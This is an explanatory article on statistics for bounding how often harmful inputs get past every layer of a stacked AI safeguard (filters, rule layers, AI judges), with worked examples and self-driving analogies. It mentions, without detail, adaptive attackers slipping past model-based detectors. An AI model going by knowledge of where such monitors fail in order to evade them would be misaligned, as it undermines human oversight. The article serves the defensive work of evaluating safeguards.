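# Combining per-layer confidence bounds into an end-to-end failure bound for stacked AI safeguards

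## What does an end-to-end failure bound claim, and what does it cost to test for one?

Companies that deploy AI systems usually put several safeguards around them, such as filters, lists of forbidden patterns, and a second AI model that reviews the first one's work. No safeguard catches everything, so developers use several in sequence, relying on later ones to stop what earlier ones miss. Engineers call this defence in depth, and according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), AI developers are adopting it to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. An end-to-end failure bound is an upper limit, backed by tests and stated with a level of confidence, on how often a harmful input gets past all the safeguards.

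### The stack and its miss rates

A chatbot might have three safeguards. An input filter reads the user's message before the model does and blocks it if it looks malicious. A rule layer blocks text that matches fixed patterns. An output classifier, often a small model trained for this one job, reads the chatbot's answer and withholds it if it is harmful. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) covers all three types and reports that attackers who adapt often get past model-based detectors, while rules take a lot of human work to write and generalise poorly.

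Each safeguard in a stack is a layer. Any layer can stop a harmful input, so the input gets through only if every layer misses it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied a real stack built for AI agents that act through software tools. It combines 174 pattern rules with several judges, which are language models that read a proposed action and return a verdict. Each added layer can also raise false alarms, but the end-to-end failure rate counts only the harmful inputs that every layer misses.

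A layer misses an input when it fails to stop one that it should stop. An output classifier may never see the input, so it misses when it lets through the harmful answer that the input produced. A layer's miss rate is the probability that it misses an input drawn from a stated distribution of harmful inputs. The joint miss rate is the probability that all layers miss the same input, which is the end-to-end failure rate of the stack. If the filter misses 100 out of 10,000 harmful inputs and the classifier also misses 100, each has a miss rate of 1%. To find their joint miss rate, we have to count the inputs that both missed, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

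A miss rate is defined only for a stated distribution of inputs. With the same rules, Yang's rule layer missed 6.1% of the actions it should have blocked in one collection of test cases and 52.9% in another, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud credentials and software supply chains. A joint miss rate therefore makes sense only if every layer faces the same distribution.

### From a clean test to a bound

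Testing can only estimate a layer's miss rate. A tester runs n harmful inputs through the layer, counts the misses, and computes an upper confidence bound from the count. If the test were repeated many times, the bound would fall below the true miss rate in at most a fraction α of the repetitions. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05.

The simplest case is a test without any miss. A layer with miss rate p stops one randomly drawn harmful input with probability 1 − p, and stops n independently drawn inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a clean run. The bound sits at the value of p where the chance of a clean run has dropped to α:

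(1 − p)^n = α, and therefore p = 1 − α^(1/n).

If the true rate is higher than the zero-miss bound, a clean run has probability below α, so the method rarely gives a bound that is too low. For large n, the bound is close to ln(1/α)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is 2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. A thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.299%, or about one in 334.

A tester might prefer a more optimistic figure, for instance by assuming that the next test would have been a miss and reporting 1/(n + 1), here about 0.1%. Scholz (2007) calculated in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions* that this figure carries only 63% confidence.

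When misses occur in the test, the same reasoning leads to the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. For k misses in n tests, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer misses equals α. Solving for it generally requires software. In Scholz's example of 12 events in 1,600 trials, the observed rate is 0.75% and the 95% upper bound is 1.21%. The method is called exact because its coverage never drops below the stated level, though for many true rates it is higher. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this bound to the rate at which AI judges miss attacks.

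### What the 95% refers to

Scholz points out that a statement such as "below 0.299% at 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. The first is the miss rate on future inputs. The second concerns random variation in the tests already run, and it describes the method rather than the particular result. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes a procedure that captures the true value in a known share of repeated samples from the single interval it produced, which either contains the true value or doesn't. People tend to confuse the two.

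Many readers mistake the 95% for the chance that this particular bound is correct. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found misreadings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including experienced people. Even *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), which sets strict conditions for such statistics, explains 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the property holds.

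The two readings can differ widely. In an invented market of 10,000 filters, 9,900 have a true miss rate of 0.4% and 100 have a true miss rate of 0.01%. Each filter goes through 1,000 tests. A worse filter has a 1.8% chance of passing them all, so about 180 of the worse filters do, along with about 90 of the better ones. All 270 get the bound of 0.299%, which is wrong for two thirds of them. The method's guarantee still holds, because the bound is wrong for only 180 of the 10,000 filters tested. To say how likely it is that one particular bound holds, a tester also needs to know, or assume, how common good and bad filters were before testing.

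### The price of direct testing

Solving the formula for the number of tests shows how many a target rate requires. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, lists the first three counts of clean tests in the table below, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the next two. The remaining entries follow from the same equations. Collins (2010) calculated the 46 in the right-hand column for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Binomial Distribution*.

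| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no miss | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | about 474,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, because the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6.

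Allowing for one miss raises the required number of tests by close to 60%, from 2,995 to 4,742. The tester has to fix the number of tests beforehand or use a sequential method that allows for stopping rules which depend on results, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes for an audit of the same form. Planning 2,995 tests and extending to 4,742 if one miss appears doesn't give 95% confidence, because the layer gets two chances to pass. A layer whose true miss rate is exactly 0.001 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

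A layer that meets the target can still fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.0005, half the target of 0.001, the chance of 2,995 clean results is only about 22%. A tester who wants a good chance of a clean run therefore needs a layer whose miss rate is far below the target.

Public test suites for AI models are small compared with these numbers. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so a clean result on it bounds the harm rate at 0.14%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, gives a bound of 0.57%. A model that causes harm on one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench. Kaur finds these suites mostly adequate for common harms, say one in a hundred, but they fall short for rare and severe ones.

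Developers of self-driving cars faced the same testing problem earlier. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated the data needed to show directly that a car's vision system meets a better-than-human standard for fatal accidents. In the best case, the test would need 1.5 trillion labelled video frames, which would cost 1.16 trillion euros to label. Engineers turn to redundancy because of such costs. Each redundant part needs to meet only a much looser target, which makes the tests affordable.

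### Conditions behind any such bound

All of this assumes n independent draws, each with the same probability of a miss. That model applies only if four conditions hold.

The tests must be independent draws. Testers often write prompts from a few dozen templates, and a layer that stops one prompt will probably stop others from the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, in which n prompts in clusters of m, with a correlation ρ within each cluster, carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 1,000 prompts in clusters of 25, with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 294 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur warns that putting the reduced count into the formula is only a rough guide. By the same reasoning, a hundred probes from an expert who adapts each one to the previous reply count as one trial.

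The test inputs must also represent the inputs that the bound is meant to cover. Without some assumption that links the two, a test with no failures on one distribution places no limit on the failure rate under another, and even a small difference between the distributions can invalidate the bound. Ladkin describes software with a maintenance mode that is triggered by a particular combination of inputs. In this mode, the software routinely fails at its normal task. The supplier's records contain no such episode. A customer whose inputs otherwise match the records but occasionally include that combination will see failures that the supplier's statistics did not include. Attackers make this worse because they search for such combinations. Yang therefore treats the measured rates as statements about the test collections and offers no worst-case guarantee. Choosing suitable inputs for each layer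 is a separate problem.

A person or program must then decide what counts as a miss. Ladkin requires perfect detection of failures. If a grader notices only a share s of the misses, a clean record bounds s × p, and the bound on p itself grows by a factor of 1/s. For example, a grader that overlooks one miss in five raises the bound from 0.299% to 0.374%. Unclear definitions do as much damage as overlooked misses. The judges in Yang's stack could answer "review", which passes the case to a human, and one of them did so on 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Whether "review" counts as a catch depends on whether a human is actually there to take the case. Changing how "review" was counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

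Finally, the system must stay the same during the test and afterwards. This is hard to ensure when a vendor serves the model over the internet. In 50 of 112 batches, one of Yang's judges ran on a different model version from the one requested, and in 36 of those batches the only sign of this was a field recording which model had answered each call. Srivastava's procedure ties every test result to a recorded configuration of model, prompts, tools and permissions, and the result lapses if something it depends on changes enough. Repairs also count as changes. If a developer finds a miss, adds a rule for it and then scores the same input as a success, that success provides no new information about the miss rate.

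### Three layers, a thousand tests each

In this example, the earlier chatbot, with its input filter, rule layer and output classifier, meets all four conditions. A tester draws a separate sample of 1,000 harmful inputs for each layer, and no layer misses any of its inputs. Each layer's miss rate therefore has an upper bound of 0.299% at 95% confidence.

Nobody has yet run an input through the assembled stack. If the tester had used the same 3,000 inputs to test the whole stack and seen no harm get through, the stack's failure bound would be about 0.1%. Instead, the tester has a separate bound for each of the three parts. Multiplying them would give a far smaller number from the same amount of work. What can the tester claim about the stack from these three bounds?

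## How are layer bounds multiplied, and how many tests does the product save?

The tester can multiply the three bounds if the layers' misses are independent, meaning that the joint miss rate equals the product of the layers' miss rates. A filter and a classifier that each miss 1% of harmful inputs would then both miss one harmful input in 10,000. Under this assumption, a few mediocre layers together have a very low joint miss rate, and a few small tests are enough to show this.

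### From layer bounds to a product bound

Suppose a stack has k layers with miss rates p₁ to pₖ, and the tester has computed an upper confidence bound for each, u₁ to uₖ. If every bound is at least as high as the true rate, then

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ ≤ u₁ × u₂ × … × uₖ.

With independent misses, the left side is the stack's failure rate. The right side is the product bound.

This argument needs all k bounds to hold at once. With three 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is too low can exceed 5%. The simplest remedy, called a Bonferroni correction, is to split the error allowance equally, so that each layer gets α/k instead of α. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most k × α/k = α. This correction is a little too cautious, and a more precise calculation can remove some of the excess caution.

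In the three-layer example, splitting the allowance raises each layer's bound from 0.299% to 0.409%. The product of the bounds is 6.8 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 15 million. Showing that bound directly would take about 44 million whole-stack tests with no failures, instead of the 3,000 layer tests the tester has run.

The whole saving in tests comes from assuming that the layers fail independently. No input went through two layers, so the results don't show how often the layers miss the same input. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying systems built from several AI components, stresses that only independence justifies the multiplication. The stack fails only when every layer misses, so if the layers tend to miss the same inputs, the true failure rate is higher than the product.

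### The root of the target

A tester can also start from a target P for the whole stack and work back to the layers. Each layer then has to show a miss rate of only P^(1/k), the k-th root of the target. For a target of one in a million, that is one in a thousand with two layers and one in a hundred with three. Putting this rate and the allowance α/k into the zero-miss formula gives the number of clean tests for each layer:

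n = ln(k/α) / P^(1/k).

A whole-stack test needs ln(1/α)/P. The first count grows with P^(−1/k) and the second with P^(−1), so the gap widens as the target gets stricter. Dividing the whole-stack count by the total for all k layers gives the savings factor that Gottschalk and colleagues derived for redundant vision systems in cars:

savings factor = 1 / (k · P^(1−1/k) · (1 − ln k/ln α)).

The saving comes from the power of P. The factor k appears because each layer needs its own test set, and the last bracket accounts for splitting the error allowance between layers. At 95% confidence that bracket is 1.23 for two layers and 1.37 for three, so the split increases the number of tests only modestly.

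The next table applies the formula to a target of one in a million at 95% confidence.

| Layers | Miss rate each layer must rule out | Clean tests per layer | Clean tests in total | Savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole-stack test) | 0.0001% | about 3 million | about 3 million | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 3,689 | about 7,400 | 406 |
| 3 | 1% | 410 | about 1,200 | 2,439 |
| 4 | 3.2% | 139 | about 560 | about 5,400 |
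| 5 | 6.3% | 73 | about 370 | about 8,200 |

The second layer saves almost 3 million tests, the third about 6,100, the fourth fewer than 700 and the fifth fewer than 200. Showing a very low failure rate takes the most tests, and with two layers each one only has to meet the square root of the overall target. Each further layer relaxes the others' targets by a smaller factor, while needing its own test set and taking a share of the error allowance. With ten layers the total is still around 200 tests.

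The product saves more tests as the target gets stricter. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about 3 billion clean runs. By the product argument, three layers would need about 12,300 tests in total. Making the target a thousand times stricter requires a thousand times as many tests by direct sampling, but only ten times as many with three layers.

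The total cost of testing is lowest when each layer's target miss rate is proportional to its cost per test, so equal targets are cheapest only if every layer costs the same to test. Suppose a rule check costs one cent and a human-graded test of an output classifier costs one euro. For a combined target of one in a million, the cheapest split is a miss rate of one in 10,000 for the rules and one in 100 for the classifier. That takes about 37,000 rule tests and 370 classifier tests and costs about 740 euros, compared with about 3,700 euros for equal targets. This split works only if the rules are good enough to meet the stricter target.

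All these counts assume that the tests find no misses, which is less likely than the small counts suggest. If three layers each miss one input in a thousand, ten times better than the table requires, and their misses are independent, the stack fails one time in a billion and would almost certainly pass 3 million whole-stack tests. Yet each layer has only a 66% chance of getting through 410 tests without a miss, and the chance that all three do so is only 29%. Allowing one miss per layer raises the count to about 600 tests each and the chance that all three pass to about two thirds. The total is still under 2,000 tests, far fewer than 3 million, but a tester should plan for some misses from the start.

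### The same argument in self-driving cars

Gottschalk and colleagues applied their formula to a vision system allowed to cause at most one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres. Testing against that limit would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames in the best case. With two independent subsystems, each must be shown to fail critically no more than once in about 71,000 kilometres, and the total falls to 52.2 million frames. At the paper's lowest labelling price, that is about 40 million euros instead of 1.16 trillion.

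For three subsystems, they report 1.54 million frames. That figure seems to omit the correction for splitting the error allowance, which their other results include; with it, the formula gives about 2.1 million. Their worst case falls from 23,000 trillion frames to 98.9 billion with two subsystems and 1.95 billion with three. They call the three-subsystem numbers almost realizable, but their own experiments found strongly correlated errors. They also calculate that proving independence would take about as much effort as testing the whole system directly.

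Mobileye, which develops self-driving and driver-assistance systems, built its design around this argument. It has developed one channel that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, validating a system that merges all sensors into one picture takes hundreds of millions of hours of driving data, while validating separate channels takes only tens of thousands. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) gives a smaller reduction, from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

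The larger claim is consistent with the formula. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, sets a target in *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* of one perception failure that causes an accident in 50 million hours. This is a thousand times better than his estimate for human drivers, and he chose it because a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis would otherwise have accidents too often. Showing directly that a system meets the target at 95% confidence takes 150 million failure-free hours. The square root of the target is one failure in about 7,100 hours, and showing that rate for each of two channels takes about 26,000 failure-free hours per channel.

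Shashua supports the multiplication with an analogy. If you carry an iPhone and an Android phone, he says, the probability that both crash at the same moment is in all likelihood the product of their individual crash probabilities. That is reasonable for software crashes, but a shared cause such as water can make both phones fail together.

The calculated joint failure rate also depends on the unit of time used in the multiplication. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, multiplies two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours and gets one joint failure in 100 million hours. Multiplying the failure rates per minute would have given one joint failure in 6 billion hours, because the two failures would have to fall within the same minute, rather than the same hour, to count as joint. Gottschalk and colleagues used kilometres, and if they had treated each frame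 as a separate trial, the saving with two subsystems would have been ten times larger. For a stack of AI safeguards, the input is a natural unit when every layer judges the same one. If an attack stretches over a long conversation, the product depends on whether the tester chooses a message or the whole conversation as the unit.

### Approximate independence and voting

Mobileye's researchers stated their assumption more carefully in an earlier paper. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call two failures "one side c-approximate independent" if

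P(both fail) ≤ c · P(first fails) · P(second fails).

With c = 1, joint failures are no more common than under independence, while with c = 100 they can be up to a hundred times as common. The condition is one-sided because failures that coincide less often than under independence don't invalidate the bound.

The paper's design has three subsystems and follows the majority, so it overlooks a danger only if at least two of them do. There are three pairs, and if each subsystem overlooks a danger with probability at most p, the majority does so with probability at most 3cp². False alarms at high speed can also cause accidents, and including them doubles the bound to 6cp². For a target of one in a billion and c = 1, p has to be about one in 77,000. The paper can therefore replace a billion test examples with a number on the order of 100,000 for each subsystem. The number of tests grows with the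 square root of c, so c = 100 would require ten times as many.

The argument for a small c is based on how the sensors work. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect cameras to miss objects in such weather and lidar to report objects that are not there. These are good reasons to expect fewer joint failures, but they don't establish a value for c. In their later slides, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz still assume independence in the theorem that three systems with error rate ε have a majority error on the order of ε².

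Adding a third component lowers the failure rate less in a majority vote than in a stack. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the methods behind the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In a simplified example, three sensors face 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. Assuming the sensors fail independently, they estimate that the car fails to brake in 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Matching that estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 clean tests, a hundred times as many. If one detection were enough to trigger braking, as in a stack, the same data would give a failure rate of about 6 in a billion. But the car would also brake for any sensor's false alarm, which is why engineers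 often prefer a vote. Both figures are average estimates, and an upper confidence bound would be higher.

### Practical reasons for testing layers separately

Even a company that could run millions of tests has reasons to test layers one at a time. It may buy its input filter from a vendor, write its own rules and add an output classifier months later, so it can't test the complete stack until the last part arrives. Testing a single layer also takes less compute, since a filter can classify stored prompts without the chatbot answering them. Similarly, Mobileye checks perception components offline on recordings from customers' cars.

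Some checks cannot take place at the same time. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care robot that has to visit several rooms. One layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions and rules before it looks at its surroundings. Another uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in a room, which might be closed for a medical procedure. A third controls the robot's movement. Each check needs information that becomes available only at its own stage, so the paper recommends certifying each layer separately. Multiplying these layers' miss rates would make no sense, because they guard against different dangers and all three have to work, but the reason for testing them separately also applies to stacked safeguards.

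Whole-stack tests also provide little data on the later layers, because an input stops at the first layer that catches it. If each of three layers independently misses 1% of inputs, then out of 3 million test inputs, about 30,000 reach the second layer and 300 reach the third.

The savings may matter most when a developer updates the stack. Weast points out that a single fused system has to start its validation again after every software change. In the stack with a target of one in a million, a developer who replaces the output classifier every month needs 410 new clean tests each time, or about 4,900 a year. Repeating the whole-stack test each month would take 36 million tests a year.

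Improving one layer doesn't always improve the stack. When Yang added a package of cloud rules to the rule layer of an AI agent's safeguards, that layer's miss rate fell by 20%. The product of the layers' miss rates would also fall by 20%, but the layers together caught no more than before.

### Redundancy among other ways to reduce testing

Testers can also run fewer tests by using a product that doesn't assume independence. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines sampling with mathematical proof. If a proof covers all inputs except a region that makes up a share w of them, the total failure rate is w times the failure rate inside that region. The formula is true by definition because the second factor is measured only on inputs in the region. Testers only have to sample that region, which reduces the number of tests by a factor of 1/w. If w is one in a thousand, 3 billion tests become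 3 million. This saving is much smaller than three independent layers would give, and it requires a proof that developers of language-model safeguards rarely have.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) compared ten ways to reduce road testing for driver-assistance and self-driving systems in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. One is redundancy, described in an annex to ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicle safety. They think it has significant potential and that its effect is easy to calculate, but they give it their lowest rating for use on systems whose inner workings the tester doesn't know, because someone has to look inside the channels for shared ways of failing, and a simplified model may miss some. In most cases they would apply the method only to parts of a system, because a fully independent second channel for something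 as complex as automatic emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable. They also warn that it can be hard to work out how much confidence the separate channel tests give in the whole system.

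## What confidence level does a product of bounds carry?

Splitting the 5% error allowance between the three layers in the example gave a product bound of 6.8 × 10⁻⁸. Other methods give lower bounds from the same 3,000 clean tests, one of them almost 70 times lower. To compare them, suppose that the layers' misses are independent, so that the stack's failure rate is exactly p₁ × p₂ × p₃. A bound can then be too low only because of luck in the tests.

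### The chance that every bound holds

If layer i's bound is too low in at most a share αᵢ of repetitions, all the bounds hold together with probability at least

1 − (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ).

This is the Bonferroni inequality behind the correction used earlier, and it holds however the layer tests are related. If the tester draws a separate random sample for each layer, the probabilities multiply, and all the bounds hold together with probability at least

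(1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₖ).

Three 95% bounds hold together with at least 85% confidence by the Bonferroni inequality, or 85.7% if the layers are tested on separate samples. With ten layers, these figures fall to 50% and 60%. To reach 95% for three layers together, each bound needs a confidence of 98.33% by Bonferroni or 98.30% with separate samples. The choice makes little difference to the product, which is 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ by Bonferroni and 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ with separate samples.

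The 85.7% is not overly pessimistic. Suppose each layer misses 0.3% of harmful inputs. Each then has a 4.96% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a miss, which would give it a bound of 0.299%, slightly below the true rate. At least one of the three bounds is wrong in 14.1% of repetitions, close to the 14.3% that 85.7% confidence allows.

### When the product holds although a bound fails

A claim about the stack holds if the product of the bounds is at least the true failure rate, so the other bounds can make up for one that is too low. The stack with three miss rates of 0.3% fails on 2.70 inputs in 100 million. Three clean tests give a product of 2.68 in 100 million, which is slightly too low. A single miss in any test raises that layer's bound to 0.47% and the product to 4.2 in 100 million. The product is therefore too low only when all three tests are clean, which happens about once in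 8,200 repetitions.

For some other stacks, the product is too low more often. If the rule layer and the output classifier miss everything, their bounds are 100% and the stack fails whenever the filter misses. If the filter misses slightly more than 0.299% of inputs, the product is too low in 5% of repetitions. The guaranteed confidence of a product of unadjusted 95% bounds is therefore at least 85.7% with separate samples, and at most 95% in any case.

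The product of three 95% bounds has a confidence level of at least about 95%, by an approximate argument. On a logarithmic scale, the product becomes a sum, and each bound lies about 1.645 standard errors above its estimate. The three margins add up to 1.645 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃), where each s is a layer's standard error. Random errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the sum is only √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²). The total margin is therefore at least 1.645 times the standard error of the sum, and if the three layers have equal standard errors, the confidence is about 99.8%. But the normal approximation behind this calculation needs many misses in every test. Harris (1976) warns in *A Survey of Statistical Methods in Systems Reliability Using Bernoulli Sampling* that several large-sample methods perform very badly when reliability is high, and that the true confidence of the published methods is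 generally unknown.

Clean tests allow a firmer statement. Suppose the tester decides beforehand to claim a bound of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ only if all three tests are clean. If the true product of the miss rates is higher, at least one layer must miss more than 0.299% of inputs. That layer has less than a 5% chance of a clean test, so the tester makes a false claim in fewer than 5% of repetitions. Unadjusted bounds therefore carry 95% confidence for this limited claim. With separate samples, the error rate is at most 0.05³, or one in 8,000, so the bound could be much lower and still carry 95% confidence.

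### Buehler's construction

Robert Buehler worked out how far such a bound can be lowered in *Confidence Intervals for the Product of Two Binomial Parameters* (1957). He applied his method to a parallel system, which, like a stack of safeguards, works as long as one of its parts works. Lloyd and Kabaila (2010) write in *Letter to the Editor* that this choice of example kept the method virtually unknown outside reliability engineering for more than 40 years.

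For a stack, the method works as follows:

1. List every possible combination of miss counts in the layer tests, and rank these results from the strongest evidence of a low failure rate to the weakest.
2. For each conceivable combination of true miss rates, calculate the probability of getting a result that ranks at least as high as the observed one.
3. Reject every combination for which this probability is α or less.
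4. Report the largest product of miss rates among the combinations that remain.

The combinations considered include the true miss rates, which the tester rejects in at most a share α of repetitions. Whenever the tester does not reject them, the reported maximum is at least the true product. Li (2026) gives the full proof in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* and also proves that no better bound exists for the same ranking.

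The second proof starts with a rival method that never reports a higher bound for a better-ranked result, but whose bound for some result is lower than Buehler's. Some combination that Buehler's method keeps for that result then has a product above the rival bound. If that combination is the true one, results ranked at least as high as that result occur with probability greater than α, and the rival bound is too low for all of them, so the rival method doesn't have the stated confidence.

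With clean tests, the calculation needs no computer. Three clean tests rank above everything else, so the probability in the second step is just the chance of three clean tests. The tester has to find the largest p₁ × … × pₖ for which

(1 − p₁)^n₁ × … × (1 − pₖ)^nₖ ≥ α.

For small miss rates this is nearly the same as

n₁p₁ + … + nₖpₖ ≤ ln(1/α).

Each term is the number of misses to expect in one layer's test. At 95% confidence, the layers can have about three expected misses between them. Numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each layer gets ln(1/α)/k expected misses, and the bound is about

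(ln(1/α)/k)^k / (n₁ × … × nₖ).

In the example, each layer gets one expected miss in 1,000 tests, a miss rate of 0.1%, so the bound is 1.0 × 10⁻⁹. Miss rates of 0.2%, 0.05% and 0.05% also give three expected misses in total, but their product is half as large. The unadjusted product uses a miss rate of 0.299% for every layer, which would give about nine expected misses in total and make it very unlikely to see none.

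*Optimal Upper Confidence Limits for Products of Poisson Parameters* (Harris and Soms, 1980) calculates these limits for parallel systems. For two components with no failures, its table gives 1.33 at 90% confidence, and dividing that by the product of the two test counts gives the upper limit. The formula gives the same number, (2.303/2)² ≈ 1.33.

| Calculation for three layers with 1,000 clean tests each | Bound if misses are independent | About one in |
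|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 98.33% confidence per layer | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 15 million |
| Separate samples, 98.30% confidence per layer | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 15 million |
| Unadjusted, 95% confidence per layer | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 37 million |
| Buehler, 95% confidence for the stack | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion |

Buehler's method also reduces the number of tests needed to meet a given target. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with three layers takes 100 failure-free tests per layer, compared with 410 under the Bonferroni correction. With two layers, it takes 1,498 per layer, compared with 3,689. In both cases, the total across all layers is about the number of tests a single layer would need to rule out the per-layer failure rate that multiplies out to the target, which is 1% for three layers and 0.1% for two.

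### Ranking results that contain misses

Any sensible ranking of the test results puts no misses in any of the three layers first. Once a layer misses something, the tester has to decide how the results compare. For example, two misses by the filter and none elsewhere might be better or worse evidence than one miss each by the filter and the classifier. With 1,000 tests per layer there are about a billion possible results, and Harris says how to choose a ranking is "by no means clear".

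Buehler suggested calculating a confidence limit for each of two components at level √(1 − α) and ranking results by the product of the two limits. Harris and Soms instead add a constant (1.1 in their examples) to each component's failure count and rank results by the product of these sums. For two components with up to five failures each, the two rankings gave practically the same limits.

A poor ranking of test results can make the bound much looser. For example, results could be ranked by the estimated failure rate of the stack, which is the product of the observed miss rates. This estimate is zero whenever any layer has a clean test, so three clean tests would tie with a result in which the filter caught everything and the other two layers missed all 1,000 inputs. The bound for three clean tests would then have to cover stacks in which only one layer works, and it would rise from 1.0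 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.299%, three million times higher. Adding a constant to each miss count avoids these ties.

The tester must also choose the ranking before seeing the results. Suppose the planned ranking puts three clean tests first and ties the three results with exactly one miss for second. If one layer then has a single miss, the bound is about 4.0 × 10⁻⁹. A tester who chose the ranking after seeing that the filter had the miss could rank a single filter miss ahead of a single miss by the rules or the classifier, which would lower the bound to 2.2 × 10⁻⁹.

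Each of these rankings is valid if the tester commits to it in advance. Picking one after the tests makes the bound too low too often. Suppose each layer of a stack misses 0.131% of inputs, so that the stack's failure rate is just above 2.2 × 10⁻⁹. A tester who picks the ranking afterwards reports too low a bound whenever the tests produce at most one miss in total, which happens in 9.7% of repetitions, almost twice the permitted 5%. Li's remedy is to name a few rankings beforehand, split the error allowance between them and use the best of the resulting limits. Alternatively, the tester can write the rule for choosing a ranking into the ranking itself.

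Lloyd and Kabaila point out that rankings based on an estimate of the failure rate usually give Buehler limits that are wider than necessary in large samples. Ranking by an approximate confidence limit solves this, but the ranking then changes with the confidence level, so a 99% upper limit can be lower than a 95% one. Dinev (2015), in *Buehler confidence regions and the comparison of diagnostic tests*, shows that this can't happen if the same ranking is used at every confidence level.

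*A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (1991) gives examples showing that, in systems that need all their components, the confidence interval can get longer even though the estimated reliability goes up. This can happen because Buehler's method only ensures that a better-ranked result never gets a worse limit, and a higher estimate doesn't always mean a better rank.

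A tester can avoid ranking altogether by accepting a looser bound. Harris's own method treats the miss counts as Poisson variables and takes the differences between the layers' counts as given. The probabilities of the remaining outcomes then depend only on the product of the miss rates. For the three clean tests, this gives a 95% bound of about 8.1 × 10⁻⁹, eight times Buehler's but still well below the unadjusted product. Hwang (1971), in *Interval Estimation of Functions of Bernoulli Parameters with Reliability and Biomedical Applications*, gets exact limits without the Poisson approximation. His method tests each component until it has failed a preset number of times. For a stack, the roles of success and failure are swapped.

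### Computing the limit without overstating safety

Buehler's method can also give a lower limit on the reliability of a system that needs every component to work. Li considers two such components, one with 6 tests without a failure and the other with 8. At 90% confidence, Buehler's method gives a lower limit of 0.681. Multiplying the components' separate limits gives 0.417 with the Bonferroni correction and 0.511 without it. The 0.511 limit has a guaranteed confidence of only 81%, though Li notes that its actual confidence may be higher.

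In this example, the two extra tests of the better-tested component don't change the limit. It is 0.1^(1/6), and it would be the same after 8,000 clean tests of that component, because all the remaining unreliability could be in the other one. In a stack, by contrast, every additional clean test of any layer lowers the bound.

When no simple formula exists, a computer has to search for the worst combination that the test results don't reject, which for a reliability limit is the one with the lowest reliability. If the search stops before finding it, the reported limit is too high. In Li's example, component reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.85 have a 10.3% chance of producing 14 clean tests, so the method doesn't reject them. A program that stops there reports their product, 0.7225, instead of 0.681. If the true reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the system's reliability is 0.72, and the tests are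 all clean in 11.3% of repetitions. The reported limit exceeds the true reliability in each of those repetitions, so its confidence level is at most 88.7%, not 90%.

For a stack, the same mistake makes the failure bound too low. After three clean tests of 1,000 inputs each, the rejection step does not rule out miss rates of 0.19%, 0.05% and 0.05%. A search that stopped at this combination would give a bound of 4.75 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than half the correct one.

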